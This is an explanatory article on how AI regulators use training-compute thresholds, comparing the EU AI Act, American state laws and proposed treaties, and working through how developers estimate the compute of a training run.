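# Training-compute thresholds as a checkable substitute for classifying AI models by capability

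## What is a training-compute threshold, and why would a regulator use one?

A training-compute threshold is a rule that sorts AI models by the amount of arithmetic used to train them. Developers of models above the threshold take on extra duties, such as testing and reporting. Under the best-known example, the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model (one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, like the language models behind chatbots) counts as posing "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, unless its developer shows otherwise. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) describes the law as regulating general-purpose models "according to their capabilities", and the operation count is a substitute for judging each model's capabilities individually.

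Most models are very unlikely to cause large-scale harm, so a regulator who wants to look hard at the few that might must first pick them out. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, divide this into five decisions: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, what metric to use to identify those models, what value of the metric to use as the cutoff, and what duties follow. Other laws settle the metric and cutoff with a simple number. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, puts special duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. User numbers are fairly easy to establish and roughly track the reach that legislators cared about, though presumably no legislator believed that a platform becomes dangerous at exactly 45 million users.

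### Companies that grade their own models

The obvious way to classify AI models is by capability, which means testing what each one can do. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards, while regulators have used training compute as a proxy for capability.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets its thresholds in words. One covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. A higher one covers models that could replace the few hundred world-leading specialists whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft a report. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling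 Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances, chiefly when a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the company has cut important information from the public report. In July 2026 Anthropic judged that its Claude Opus 5 model had reached the lower weapons threshold but not the higher one, and applied protections it calls ASL-3. It also placed Claude Mythos 5.1 between the two thresholds, "with some uncertainty".

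OpenAI has two capability levels, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the first model at the Critical level, saying that Astra can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Staff worried that it might have been trained on the test material, so they built a new set of 20 recently disclosed flaws, and experts also tested it against a hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. A company's grading of its own model can therefore have real consequences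 for the company, but nobody outside OpenAI could have repeated this assessment before release without its cooperation.

An outside body has several reasons to want something firmer, and the most obvious is the developer's incentive to deploy. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, an essay on the 2024 version of the company's policy, objected that employees design the tests as they go and send the results to a chief executive who is "hugely incentivized to decide to deploy".

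Classifying models by capability would be difficult even if everyone involved were scrupulous. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automated AI research, and that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It reworded the threshold in April and again in July, and conceded that the threshold had been hard to make measurable. Results also depend on how hard the testers try. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as prompting it to reason step by step.

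Even the term "AI Safety Level" (the ASL in ASL-3) has changed meaning between versions of Anthropic's policy, so readers have to work out which meaning a document uses. In the first policy, from September 2023, it could mean a class of models or a set of safeguards. From October 2024 it meant only safeguards. The current policy keeps the term for protections already in place and no longer lists the controls that more capable future models would need, because Anthropic found such lists too rigid.

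Anthropic itself writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must provide risk analyses and which analyses are good enough. A compute threshold lets a regulator make the first decision with little work, which matters to a small office. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained powers to demand documents from AI developers, evaluate their models and fine them up to 3% of global turnover. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible had 36 people.

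### What the number counts

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large or small values. FLOP measures the number of operations and is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the measure of speed that chip makers advertise.

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. Training exposes the model to data and adjusts the parameters so that its output improves. Training compute is the total number of operations, or FLOP, in that process. In Heim and Koessler's example, an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip capable of 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs at full speed for a week. That chip would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

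Developers use many chips at once, and newer ones. An Nvidia H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second, but chips in a large training run spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. If they achieve 40% of that speed, ten thousand of them perform 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations per second, and complete 10^25 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 operations costs $7 million, assuming a rental price of $1.80 per chip-hour, which they call rather optimistic. At the same price and 40% utilisation, it would cost about $12.5 million. Neither figure includes salaries or any computing beyond the main run.

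Pre-training is the first and usually the largest phase of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. Post-training covers the later phases that shape the model's behaviour and skills, such as fine-tuning on selected examples or reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training process rewards the good ones. Inference is the use of the model to produce answers, and it does not add to training compute once the model is finished.

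Until recently, the difference between "pre-training compute" and "training compute" hardly mattered. Heim and Koessler (2024) reported that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) cited an estimate that post-training took about 20% of the total compute for DeepSeek-R1, a model built for step-by-step reasoning. They added that they probably would not have predicted this a year earlier.

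### Why anyone expected compute to indicate capability

The expectation rests on scaling laws. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. When researchers trained models of many sizes, they found that loss fell along a smooth curve as training compute rose. A common form of the curve is loss ≈ E + A/C^α, where C is training compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are constants fitted to the data. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same fraction of the error above the floor, so a developer can forecast a model's loss before building it. Erben and colleagues reproduce a plot of 231 language models in which the larger runs reach lower loss. The argument that more compute brings more capability also relies on models with lower loss tending to do better at tasks that people care about, a looser relationship than the one between compute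 and loss.

Scaling laws summarize past experiments and concern only loss. Heim and Koessler, who defend the threshold, link compute to risk in three steps. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, though none of these correlations is perfect. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk".

### The properties that its defenders claim

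Heim and Koessler list six useful properties of training compute, and the executive summary of the Joint Research Centre study lists four. The four that appear in both are these:

- Compute tracks capability, for the reasons just given.
- Developers know the figure early. They can estimate it from the model's design and the amount of data before training starts, and they have every reason to do so, since a leading run ties up tens of thousands of chips. A capability test has to wait until there is a model to test. A regulator with an early figure can ask for precautions during training, such as security against theft of the model.
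- Outsiders can check it. A cloud company that rents out chips can see how much computation a customer uses without seeing the customer's data or the design of the model.
- The burden falls on well-funded developers. Cost rises in step with compute, so a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about ten times as much as one of 10^25, and a suitably high line leaves out most start-ups and university groups.

The claim that outsiders can check training compute draws on a broader argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Of the three technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms are hard to control because they are easy to copy and share. Compute for large-scale training is difficult to hide because it requires thousands of specialised chips, a large data centre and a great deal of electricity. A handful of companies also dominate key steps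 in making the chips.

Heim and Koessler add that compute is simple and cheap to calculate, and hard to game. A developer might be able to adjust a model's score on a particular benchmark to escape regulation without changing much about what the model can do. But cutting training compute makes the model worse if its design and training method stay the same. Heim and Koessler accept that better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability, but they class this as natural progress, not circumvention. The distinction does little to help a regulator with a fixed threshold, since an equally capable model ends up below it either way.

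The agreement between these works is weaker evidence than it looks because Lennart Heim is an author of all three. The first property in the two lists also changes slightly, from "risk-tracking" in the 2024 paper to "capability-tracking" in the 2025 study, which is a narrower claim and easier to defend.

### Checkability and validity

A criterion for classifying AI models can be judged on whether someone outside the company can verify the result and whether that result measures what the regulator cares about. A criterion can do well on one and badly on the other. Anyone with satellite images can measure the floor area of a data centre, but they would learn almost nothing about the models inside it. An expert panel's finding that a model could replace a weapons specialist directly addresses the regulator's concern, but an outsider must either trust the panel or repeat its work. Compute is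 attractive because it seems to do tolerably well on both.

Outsiders could check training-compute figures more thoroughly than anyone now does. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) looked at three jurisdictions and found that all of them rely on figures that companies report themselves. None has an independent technical means of confirming a figure, or of confirming that a developer has disclosed every relevant run. For now, a regulator who uses a compute threshold still has to take the company's word, but about a quantity instead of a capability. That is still useful, because an understated operation count is a false statement of fact that rental records or a former employee could expose, whereas a generous judgement about what a model can do is hard to prove wrong.

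*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong. Pre-training compute served as an early test of which models to regulate, but reinforcement learning and the computation spent while a model is answering have since grown in relative importance. The paper also points out that a system trained on specialised data could be dangerous in one field and still score poorly on general tests. This would also be a problem for a regulator who measured general capability directly. *Beyond Training* (2026) accepts compute thresholds as a "pre-screen" at the training stage but denies that they can govern what happens to a model afterwards.

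How accurate a proxy must be depends on the duties it triggers. Heim and Koessler would attach only light, provisional duties to a crude metric, such as notifying the regulator and testing the model, and would base heavier restrictions on the test results. Under that arrangement, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold loses some time and money. The opposite error is worse, because a dangerous model below the threshold may get no outside scrutiny unless the regulator has another way to reach it, as the AI Act allows.

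## Which laws use compute thresholds, and what happens when a model crosses one?

The EU AI Act uses training compute at two levels. Training with more than 10^23 FLOP suggests that a model is general-purpose, which brings some documentation duties, and training with more than 10^25 creates a presumption that it poses systemic risk. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26, as did an American executive order that lasted less than fifteen months. Proposed international agreements range from 10^22 to 10^27. These thresholds are hard to compare because their consequences range from having to notify the European Commission, under the EU Act, to a ban on crossing the threshold at all, under some proposed agreements.

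### Which models the AI Act covers

The Act defines a general-purpose model in words, without a specific test for developers to apply. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add an "indicative criterion": a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose 10^23 because developers typically use about that much compute to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data, and the Act's preamble already treats a billion parameters as a sign of generality. The Commission changed the figure after a public consultation because it decided that some small models among its examples were unrepresentative. Academic groups and research non-profits had trained those models purely for research.

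The criterion can misclassify models in both directions, and the guidelines allow for that. A model that only transcribes speech or only plays chess is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is still general-purpose if it can competently do many different things. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capability, and uses it because developers can estimate it fairly easily. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

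Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers that release a model under an open-source licence can be exempt from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

### What the 10^25 presumption does

*Article 51* of the EU AI Act (European Commission text) classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. Both criteria require a judgement about the model itself. Compute appears only in the article's second paragraph, which presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP.

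The European Commission's text of *Recital 111*, in the Act's preamble, explains this choice by calling compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". It says that the initial threshold should change with the technology and that benchmarks should supplement it. It also says that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities only after its release.

The presumption shifts the burden of proof to the provider. The legal test is still whether the model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, does not have to show this before imposing the extra duties. It can rely on the operation count unless the provider produces strong enough evidence that the model falls short of that level.

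The threshold was still 10^25 after the EU revised the Act in July 2026, according to the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July. The amending regulation, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in full, took effect the same day. Among other changes, it postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category based on what a system is used for. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

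### Crossing the line, step by step

Suppose a company plans to train a general-purpose model with 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP and sell it in the EU. It knows before training starts that the model will cross the threshold. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, it must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most. The Commission's guidelines call for an estimate to two significant figures and a description of how the company reached it. If the estimate were 8 × 10^24, the company would not have to notify the Commission yet, but it would have to keep counting, because its later training of the same model goes into the same total.

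With the notice, the provider can submit arguments that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. Because the provider may not have a model to test yet, the Commission accepts forecasts of benchmark scores, including forecasts from scaling laws. The provider can therefore contest the compute-based presumption with a forecast that also relies largely on compute. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that affects capability, such as the model's design, training data and the tools it will be able to use.

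A company cannot get its model exempted by pointing to safeguards, such as having trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. The Commission considers that such a model still poses systemic risks, and that the safeguards are part of how the provider deals with them.

If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first send the provider a draft decision and hear its reply. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to decide, and the provider's duties apply from the moment the model passes 10^25, even while the arguments are pending. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse the decision.

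It is unclear how often a provider could rebut the presumption. The guidelines set a demanding standard by requiring arguments that "manifestly" call it into question. But the definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models, and the Commission accepts that this level rises over time. Taken literally, the definition covers only models that match the most advanced ones, while the fixed threshold covers every general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A model slightly above the threshold therefore has a better case each year, and the Commission takes into account how far above it the model is. Each provider still has to make that case individually and comply while it waits for a decision.

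A provider that fails to notify the Commission risks a fine. The Commission can also designate the model without a notification. The duties then apply retroactively from when the model crossed the threshold, so a provider that is found out gains nothing by failing to notify.

### Designation below the line

The Commission can also designate a model that never reached 10^25. It can act on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel. It then weighs the criteria in Annex XIII, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces:

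- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, with high impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the Union
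- the number of registered end-users

Only the item on benchmarks and evaluations directly measures what the model can do. The first three describe what went into it, and the last two concern how many people use it. Because Article 51 refers to equivalent capabilities "or an impact", the Commission could presumably designate a widely used model that was much less capable than the leading ones. Reaching 10,000 business users would support designation but not guarantee it, since that figure creates a presumption only about reach.

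Designation takes effect when the Commission informs the provider. After six months the provider can ask for a reassessment, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must also publish a list of all models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

This power partly addresses the worry that a dangerous model could fall below a compute threshold, but the Commission has to learn about the model first. According to the guidelines, the duty to notify arises only when a model crosses 10^25 FLOP or, under a separate rule, when someone substantially modifies a model that already has high-impact capabilities. The Commission could add capability benchmarks that also trigger the duty. Until it does, a company whose 5 × 10^24 FLOP model matches the best in the world has no duty under Article 52 to notify the Commission.

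The Commission's small office would have to find such a model through its own work, a complaint or the scientific panel, because providers must come forward only for models above the threshold. The panel has 60 independent experts and had only recently held its first meeting when the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) came out at the end of July.

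### The duties that follow

*Article 55*, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, places four extra duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave dangerously. They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, and track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The European Commission's list of these risks includes chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI.

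None of these duties forbids a company to train or release a model merely because it has passed 10^25. The threshold mainly determines who must do the testing that a capability-based system would need in order to classify models. But the Act goes further than the notification and testing that Heim and Koessler recommended, because crossing the threshold also triggers duties to reduce risks and secure the model. A provider whose tests find little danger should have little risk to reduce, though it must still secure the model.

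Article 55 lets providers show that they comply by following an approved code of practice or by demonstrating another adequate method to the Commission. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* reports that most of the relevant providers have signed the code for general-purpose models, and that the AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues".

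The classification already affects what the AI Office asks providers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, describes the supervision before August as very cooperative.

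### The American thresholds

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. Companies that trained or planned to train a model above the threshold had to tell the federal government about the training, their measures to protect the finished model from theft, and the results of their safety tests. The order did not restrict the models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

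The order had a second threshold, of 10^23 operations, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data such as DNA. Its drafters evidently thought a specialised biological model could be worrying at a thousandth of the main threshold. The AI Act has no equivalent. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, but a model that handles only those would probably not count as general-purpose, and the rules on systemic risk would then not apply to it at any amount of compute.

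California's first attempt, a 2024 bill called SB 1047 that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. If 10^25 FLOP costs $12.5 million, as estimated earlier, then 10^26 costs about $125 million at the same price and chip utilisation, so the two tests would at first have covered nearly the same models. As computing got cheaper, the cost test would have excluded more and more models above 10^26. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports the objection that the bill could miss smaller models that had reached worrying capabilities through more efficient training.

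In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that keeps 10^26 as the definition of a "frontier model" but replaces the cost test with one for company size. A "large frontier developer" is one with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Every developer of a frontier model must publish a report when it releases the model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Large developers must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophe as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*.

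The revenue test makes the law easier on small companies, and revenue does track a company's ability to afford a compliance department. But it indicates a model's danger even less well than compute does. A start-up with no sales could spend $125 million of its investors' money on a training run and avoid the duty to publish a framework, even though its lack of revenue wouldn't make the model any safer.

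SB 53 also has no counterpart to the EU's rebuttal or designation procedures. A general-purpose model is a frontier model if its training compute exceeds 10^26 operations, regardless of what it can do. This makes the definition easier to apply, but California can't correct a misclassification the way the EU can. The lack of a rebuttal is tolerable because the law's duties are lighter, but the lack of any way to cover a dangerous model below the threshold is harder to defend.

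*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies can verify their claims. On that view, the state mainly loses information when a threshold misses some models. Singer and colleagues still count which companies to cover among the most important choices in implementing the law.

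The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 used thresholds of 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million, much like SB 1047, but amendments brought it close to California's law. The consultancy KPMG (2026) compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois and finds the same $500 million revenue test in all three, counting the revenue of affiliated companies. All three also treat a company as a frontier developer once it has started training a model and intends to use enough compute to reach the threshold. Only New York explicitly excludes accredited universities doing academic research. Large developers in New York will have to publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

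| Law | Compute figure | Other tests | What crossing it brings | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP (indicative) | Must generate language, or images or video from text; actual generality decides | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | In force |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP (rebuttable presumption) | None; the Commission can also designate models below the line | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force |
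| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the fuller duties | Release reports and incident reports; published safety framework for large developers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million; universities excluded | Published safety framework, incident reports | Enacted; takes effect January 2027 |

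The California and New York thresholds of 10^26 FLOP are ten times the EU's threshold of 10^25. Ten thousand H100 chips could reach the EU threshold in about 29 days but would need about 290 days to reach the American ones. A company whose model falls between these thresholds must evaluate it and reduce its risks to sell it in the EU, but has no duties as a frontier developer in California or New York.

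Other states have followed California. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state to enact a law of this kind, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* mentions bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

The main threat to these laws is federal preemption, in which an Act of Congress displaces state law. According to CSIS, the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, and that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years. The draft has no legal force, and in November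 2026 Singer and colleagues were still writing about how California should implement SB 53 while the federal government worked through similar questions.

### Thresholds in proposed treaties

Compute thresholds also appear in more drastic proposals, for international limits on AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four focus on verification methods and name no threshold. The other four, all from 2025, give numerical thresholds: *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, a "pause button" proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

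| Proposal | Monitoring or licence required above | Prohibited above | Limits on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP (monitoring) | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 in post-training | Monitoring from the equivalent of 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None given | 10^25 FLOP | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | 10^27 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 operations per second; prohibited above 10^19 |
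| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | 10^27 FLOP | Licence above 10^18 operations per second; prohibited above 10^20 |

A company must notify the European Commission if it trains a model with 10^25 FLOP. Two of these proposals would require a licence to use that much compute, and the other two would make it illegal. The strictest proposal, by Scher and colleagues, would start monitoring at a tenth of the compute that the Commission uses to identify a general-purpose model.

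The limits on speed determine how quickly anyone could reach a given total. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second, the most Aguirre would allow, would need about 116 days to reach 10^27 FLOP. At Miotti and colleagues' limit of 10^19, the same run would take more than three years. With Scher and colleagues' figures, sixteen H100s at 40% of full speed would reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days.

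The proposals differ so widely partly because a ban needs a different kind of threshold from a reporting rule. Koopmanschap and Barten define a compute threshold, for enforcing an agreement, as the amount above which a violation becomes possible. To prevent anyone from building a dangerous model, the threshold has to be below the smallest training run that could produce one, with some margin for error, and it has to fall as algorithms improve. A threshold that low also covers many harmless models. Their providers could argue for an exemption under the AI Act and would have to publish some reports under SB 53, but the draft by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training any model that needed more than 10^24 FLOP, even a harmless one.

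## How is the compute of a training run calculated?

Developers estimate the number of operations in a training run either from the size of the model and the amount of data it processed, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. Each method is a short multiplication, and the two give fairly similar results for most language models. Deciding which computation to include in the total is harder, and in some cases that decision changes the result far more than the choice of method does.

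### Counting from the model and its data

For a language model, training compute is approximately

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters that the model uses on each token and D is the number of tokens it processes during training. A token is a fragment of text, such as a short word or part of a longer one.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. A neural network layer that turns 1,000 input numbers into 1,000 output numbers has a million parameters, one for each pair of an input and an output. To process a token, the layer multiplies the input in each pair by the pair's parameter and adds the product to a running total for the output. Each parameter therefore requires two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, takes about 2N operations per token.

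The backward pass determines how to improve the prediction, using two calculations in each layer. One finds how the error would change with each of the layer's parameters, which shows how to adjust them. The other finds how the error would change with each of the layer's inputs, which is used to repeat the procedure in the layer before. Across all layers, each calculation takes about 2N operations, as many as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes about 4N and the two passes together take about 6N.

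This derivation follows *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models. The 6 is approximate, but the error is small. The first layer can skip the second calculation because no layer comes before it, which hardly matters in a model with many layers. Updating the parameters also takes about 18 operations per parameter with a common method called Adam, by Epoch AI's count, but developers do this only once per batch of data. With batches of 16 million tokens, as in Llama 3's pre-training, the forward and backward passes take 96 million operations per parameter, compared with 18 for the update.

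A bigger risk is that developers may count operations differently. Chips usually perform a multiplication and the following addition as one combined instruction, which some counting software records as a single operation. Chip makers count it as two when they advertise peak speeds, and the 6ND formula also counts it as two. A developer who counted it as one would report half the compute for the same run.

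Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an openly released language model, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues compare this with a more detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25, about 7% higher. The simple formula omits some of the arithmetic for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others in a text. Attention needs more arithmetic per token as texts get longer. Llama trained mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, and only about 5% of its training used texts of 131,000 tokens. Developers who trained mainly on very long texts would need the detailed count.

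D counts every token that the model processes, including repeats. One worked example in the European Commission's guidelines is a model with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 61 billion tokens of data repeated 164 times. That makes about 10 trillion training tokens and 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to pass the Commission's 10^23 criterion for a general-purpose model. Counting the data only once would have given less than a hundredth of that compute.

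In a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the parameters used on each token, which are far fewer than the total. The model sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts, and the others do no arithmetic for that token. Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them on each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Its training takes 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Using all 400 billion parameters in the formula would overstate the compute by a factor of ten. The guidelines define the formula with a model's total parameters, but they give it only for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token.

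### Counting from chips and time

The second method multiplies four quantities:

C = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. Erben and colleagues give a range of 20% to 60% for training language models. Chips failed about every three hours during Llama 3's training, but this lowered utilisation by only an estimated 1%.

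The European Commission applies the method to a language model whose developer disclosed 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. With a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second per chip and a utilisation of 50%, the calculation is 370,000 × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The 50% is an assumption, and the estimate would be 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP at 20% utilisation and 7.9 × 10^23 at 60%. Estimates from chip-hours can therefore vary threefold when the utilisation is unknown.

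The same method can test whether 3.8 × 10^25 operations is plausible for Llama 3.1 405B. Meta used 16,384 H100s. At 40% utilisation, they would perform about 6.5 × 10^18 operations per second and need about 68 days to reach that total. Large training runs usually last two to four months, so the figure is plausible. But the run would take 136 days at 20% utilisation and 45 days at 60%, so an independent estimate needs the actual training time and utilisation as well as the number of chips.

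A chip's peak speed depends on the number format, so the calculation must use the speed for the format that the developer chose. An H100, for example, works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The Commission's guidelines count every operation equally whatever its precision, so using less precise numbers does not reduce the operation count. Erben and colleagues argue that precision makes only a marginal difference to a model's capability at a given number of operations.

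They are less consistent about BitNet, an experimental design that replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations. They suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to 0.16 for such a model, dividing 6 by BitNet's 38-fold energy saving. But energy use is not a count of operations, and this change could lower the calculated compute of a run from 2 × 10^26 FLOP to about 5 × 10^24. If designs like this became common, regulators would need a rule for what counts as one operation.

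Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model and data because the hardware method requires a figure for utilisation, which Epoch, as an outsider, often has to guess. Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware method for regulation. It works for any training technique, and developers can apply it without revealing the model's design or the size of its dataset, which they usually guard more closely than the number of chips.

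The hardware method also makes it hard to exclude particular operations. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculate them in the backward pass. Repeating the entire forward pass raises the compute by a third, from 6N to 8N operations per token, without changing what the model learns. The Commission's guidelines let providers exclude this extra work, but a meter on the chips would record it. Counting operations directly with software is also difficult. Epoch AI found the forward pass easy to count, but its preferred tool overcounted some operations in the backward pass and undercounted others.

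### How far apart the two answers are

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models from Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed enough information for both. The estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They correlated strongly, with an R² of 0.897, where 1 means a perfect fit. In an earlier check on a few models, Epoch AI found no difference larger than a factor of 1.7.

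The two methods agree well, but they overlap more than they appear to. Developers often report utilisation as the number of tokens processed per second, divided by the most that the chips could process at full speed. Calculating that maximum requires the number of operations per token, which is 6N for a dense model. When this utilisation goes into the hardware formula, the chip count and peak speed cancel out and the result is 6ND again. A company that calculates both figures this way has checked its arithmetic but has not made two independent estimates. The R² is also a poor guide to any single model, because the database presumably covers runs of very different sizes, and almost any sensible estimate would rank them in roughly the right order.

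An error of a factor of 1.4 would not change which thresholds most models exceed, because the thresholds are a factor of ten apart. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, was trained with about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Even if that estimate were wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the model would still be above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below California's threshold of 10^26.

The gap between the two methods matters more for a model close to the threshold, because it can change the model's legal classification. If the methods give 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP, a typical gap, only the higher estimate makes the model subject to the presumption of systemic risk, which applies above 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates and that the average determine the classification. The result could then depend on which average is used. The body of their study uses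 the geometric mean (the square root of the product), which gives 1.01 × 10^25 here, while the annex uses the harmonic mean, which gives 9.9 × 10^24.

The European Commission accepts a single estimate, made by any method the provider judges accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, and requires providers to document their assumptions. A provider with a best estimate of 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have a true total between 5.6 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25. It would have no duty to notify the Commission based on that estimate, though it might already have crossed the 10^25 threshold. The margin also makes the second digit of a reported figure rather meaningless, since the true total behind a reported 2.3 × 10^25 could be between about 1.6 × 10^25 and 3.0 × 10^25.

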